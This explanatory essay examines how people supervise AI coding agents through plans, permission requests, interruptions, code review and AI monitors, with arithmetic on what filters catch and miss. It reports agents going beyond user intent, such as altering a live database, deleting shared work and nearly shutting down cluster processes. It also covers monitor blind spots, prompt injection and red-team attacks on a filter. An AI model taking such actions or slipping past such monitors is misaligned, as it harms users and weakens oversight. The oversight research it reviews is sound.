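People who supervise AI agents make frequent decisions and leave records of them, so companies can count how often supervisors approve, interrupt or correct an agent. Many of these records come from software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

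Suppose Amira, a programmer at a company that sells theatre tickets online, asks an agent to add a feature that lets customers swap their tickets for another night. The agent can read the company's code, change it, and run commands on her computer. The job takes several hours.

### The instruction and the plan

Amira's instruction leaves a lot open, such as how late a customer may swap and what happens if the new seat is cheaper. The agent reads the code and proposes a plan: customers can swap until an hour before the show, and the company refunds any difference in price. Amira knows that the theatres print their door lists at noon and that their contracts allow vouchers but not refunds, so she rejects the plan and explains why. Correcting the plan takes little effort because it is a page of text and the agent has not done the work yet. She decides the aim, the rules and what will count as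 finished.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session, a person gave about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each.

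People who knew the subject got more out of the agent. Sessions by apparent novices ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people at an intermediate level or above. The subject doesn't have to be programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%, so knowing about door lists may help Amira as much as knowing the programming language. But the AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so part of the link could come from how it rated them.

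### Requests for permission

Once Amira approves the plan, the agent starts work. Until August 2026, Claude Code's usual setting was to ask before running a command or changing a file. Under that setting, the feedback Amira gets is the text of one command, and she has to judge from it whether the command is safe. The text may not be enough, because a command that alters a database can look much the same whether it applies to a test copy or to the live database with everybody's bookings.

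Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log of agents that were trying to help but went further than the user intended. One agent tried to alter a live database. Another misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of people's work. A third, told to "cancel my job", looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

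Users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

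An automatic filter, itself an AI model, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the filter would have let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may read permission requests more carefully when the database is theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it wanted to make the filter the default. But ordinary users don't seem much keener on the requests, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off.

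The contrast between plans and commands suggests that people will exercise judgement when they can answer the question they are asked. Amira has opinions about refunds, but she is less likely to have one about the fortieth command she reviews in an afternoon, and automation bias makes it easy to assume that the agent knows what it is doing.

### Interrupting

Amira can also let the agent work and watch its log, which shows what it is reading, writing and running. She still has to judge whether the work is going the right way. She sees the agent writing new voucher code although the company already has some, so she stops it and tells it where to find the existing code. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too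 much.

People supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's turns (stretches of work between a person's messages) to about 9%. Experienced users were moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that these users were still paying attention. They may also have been giving the agent harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who is supervising.

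Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Someone who stops approving each command an agent runs can still control the result. Amira doesn't care which command the agent uses to search the code, as long as customers get the right seats.

The agent can stop itself too. Of Claude Code's pauses, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions give Amira feedback without her having to watch, though the data do not show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

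People can interrupt an agent only if they are there while it works. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and had three sets of changes ready for him in the morning. For such overnight jobs, his team exercises its judgement beforehand by choosing a measurable score for the agent to improve, so the agent can tell by itself whether a change helped. Anthropic collected these success stories from its customers, but even these customers still check some of the agent's work themselves. The same engineer checks each comment on a colleague's work before the agent sends it, and an engineer at another company goes back to approving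 every step when the agent works on live systems.

### Reviewing and undoing

In the afternoon the agent submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before they are added to the company's main code. Amira sees every line the agent added or removed and whether the automatic tests passed. She has to judge whether the result does what the theatres want and is good enough to release.

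*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes software as easier to inspect than most work with real consequences, but notes that checks on software are still incomplete. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. For example, they might confirm that a customer who swaps seats gets the new one, but not check what happens when two customers request the same seat at the same moment. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have overlooked the same case in each.

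When two customers turn up for one seat, Amira can undo the change to the code. Programmers save their work in reversible changes called commits, so she can restore the old version in minutes without first understanding the fault. But restoring it doesn't recall the confirmation emails that have already gone out or give both customers a seat.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have 80 irreversible actions a day. The estimate comes from an AI model that examined single actions without seeing what followed. A reversible mistake also does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time.

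### When output rises

Review takes human time, and agents have made code much faster to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and reached the target in ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

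| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (before = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them (before = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. People gave about as much careful attention as before, and the extra work went to AI reviewers or got a quick approval.

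The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. But a company undoes a change only if it notices a fault, and He and colleagues had no data on failures that customers experienced or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for depth of review as well as output.

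In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including agents that work alone, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but people's total use of new apps did not increase.

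Demirer and colleagues think that people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and launch the product. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it can't replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human effort that follows. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights:

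output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If human effort stays at 1 while code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, output would reach only 1.26.

The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Developers may also use AI to write code they once would have thought not worth writing, and that code might never have become a product no matter how many reviewers there were.

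### Two hundred checks for ten thousand actions

Suppose the agents at Amira's company take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and she has time to check 200. If she picks them at random, the number of harmful actions she finds per day is on average

10 × 200/10,000 = 0.2

or one every five days. Now suppose an AI monitor reads everything first and flags 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

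harmful actions flagged = 0.8 × 10 = 8

harmless actions flagged = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

The filter passes Amira about 108 actions, which she has time to read, and 8 of them are harmful. She can now find 40 times as many harmful actions as before. Her task is also easier, because about one in 14 of the actions she sees is harmful instead of one in a thousand, and people are less likely to miss a target when targets are common. This is why companies put AI monitors between agents and their supervisors.

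The other two harmful actions never reach her. She could spend her remaining 92 checks on the 9,892 actions that the filter passed, but she would find one of the two only about every 54 days. The filter therefore sets a ceiling on what her judgement can achieve:

share caught = share the filter flags × share of those the person recognises

A supervisor who sees 80% of an agent's harmful actions can catch at most 80% of them, however skilled or careful she is. If she recognises only half of the harmful actions she sees, she catches 40% of the total.

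Making the filter flag more actions doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's filter for Claude Code has two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second one rechecks whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured how often each version flags harmless and harmful actions. The table applies those rates to Amira's 10,000 actions, assuming she recognises every harmful action she reads.

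| Filter | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Actions flagged in all | Harmful actions found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| Invented example (80% and 1%) | 8 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone (93.4% and 8.5%) | 9.3 | 849 | 858 | 2.2 |
| Both of Anthropic's stages (83% and 0.4%) | 8.3 | 40 | 48 | 8.3 |

The first stage alone misses the fewest harmful actions, but it flags so many harmless ones that Amira can read less than a quarter of the flagged actions. The full filter misses more harmful actions, but she is better off with it because it flags fewer harmless ones. It caught 83% of harmful actions in a sample of only 52 real cases, so the share it misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

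### What the filter decides

Claude Code's filter refers even fewer decisions to a person than the table suggests. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. The system goes back to asking for approval only after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. Normally, the filter makes the decisions that Amira used to make when asked for permission.

A filter that blocks harmful actions by AI agents does fairly well compared with human approval. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged as suspicious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved the actions and 2.4% of those with the filter. Users chose which way to work, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs, and an AI model graded the harm. An experiment with paid testers found a difference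 in the same direction. At Anthropic, the filter once stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not given permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The user could have said in seconds whether they meant to allow the action, but the filter did not pass the question on to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes work on live systems.

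People can put some of their judgement into the filter beforehand. It comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, and a company can add services it trusts or actions it never allows. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set the filter not to approve messages to other people. With that rule, Amira's agent could not have sent the confirmation emails without asking her, but she would have had to think of emails in advance.

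The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that the filter is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three of its models with the filter on, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on a monitor recognising a threat.

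Some monitors review an agent's work afterwards instead of blocking actions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a monitor to review its own agents' sessions after they end, including the model's reasoning, and send suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can't prevent the first mistake, but it gives people feedback for the next session, and they can take their time over a case because no agent is waiting for an answer.

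Someone also has to check the monitor. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's filter with artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved the filter, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in one AI company's monitoring of its agents. The arithmetic above assumes that the monitor reads all 10,000 actions. If some never reach it, the most a supervisor can catch is even lower.

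### What cybernetic writers propose

Several recent papers apply cybernetics to this problem. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, start from Ashby's law and argue that people without help cannot oversee agents, because agents behave in more ways than people can respond to. They endorse a division in which machines deal with the variety while people set limits and own the consequences. Their condition for adequate oversight is roughly

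human variety × amplification ≥ variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak

Amplification here means anything that lets a person supervise more with the same attention, such as a filter. If we use the number of actions as a crude measure of variety, Amira's 200 checks need an amplification of 50 to cover 10,000 actions. Her filter exceeds that by reducing the 10,000 actions to 108, but it still misses two harmful ones. Whether the filter picks the right actions matters as much as how many it removes, and the inequality does not measure that.

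They also have a more practical idea, which is to adjust agents' freedom according to the agents' record. A company might tolerate five bad decisions in every thousand. The agents work alone while they stay within this budget and have to ask permission again once they use it up. This is a feedback loop that regulates autonomy, and people choose its set point. It depends on counting the bad decisions. If the monitor misses two in ten and nobody finds them another way, the company will overestimate its agents and give them too much freedom.

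Telukunta and colleagues support their framework with three studies of public information. They classified 82% of documented agent failures as involving more than one of their four levels, which run from the single agent to the whole fleet. None of 22 software tools fully covered the problems that arise when agents interact, and all 35 deployments they scored fell in the lowest band of their scale. These studies describe the current situation in the framework's own categories, but they don't test whether companies that follow it have fewer failures.

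Wang and colleagues propose a fast feedback loop inside a slow one. During a long job, an agent can gradually drift from the original task as its working memory fills up with error messages and intermediate results. The fast loop repeatedly reminds the agent of its instruction and makes it plan again when it strays. If the agent keeps straying, the slow loop revises the goal or asks a person. The design resembles a captain setting a heading and a steersman holding it, except that the slow loop can also change the goal by itself. For people to keep that judgement, the system has to ask them before every change to the goal. Wang and colleagues present this as a position and report no experiment comparing agents with and without the two loops.

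The idea has some indirect support. Claude Code already works somewhat like this, with a fast automatic check on each action and a person who sets the task, answers questions and reviews the result. The experiment with 1,053 testers shows that the fast check catches more dangerous commands than people do. No comparable experiment shows how well people set limits and review results in the slow loop, and the study of one company by He and colleagues suggests that this supervision becomes less thorough as output grows.

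Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026), in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0*, argue that controlling a system from outside is a mistaken approach, because an external controller has a limited view of the system and limited ways to intervene, so it can never match the variety of what it regulates. They want the software itself to check every change an AI proposes against built-in rules before the change takes effect. They have designed a programming language for this but have not yet published an evaluation of it.

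Their objection relies on the stronger form of Ashby's law, which does not hold for undoing a commit, as it does not for an off-switch. Amira can restore yesterday's code with the same command whether the agent has broken the seating plan, the vouchers or the login page, as long as she finds out that something is wrong.
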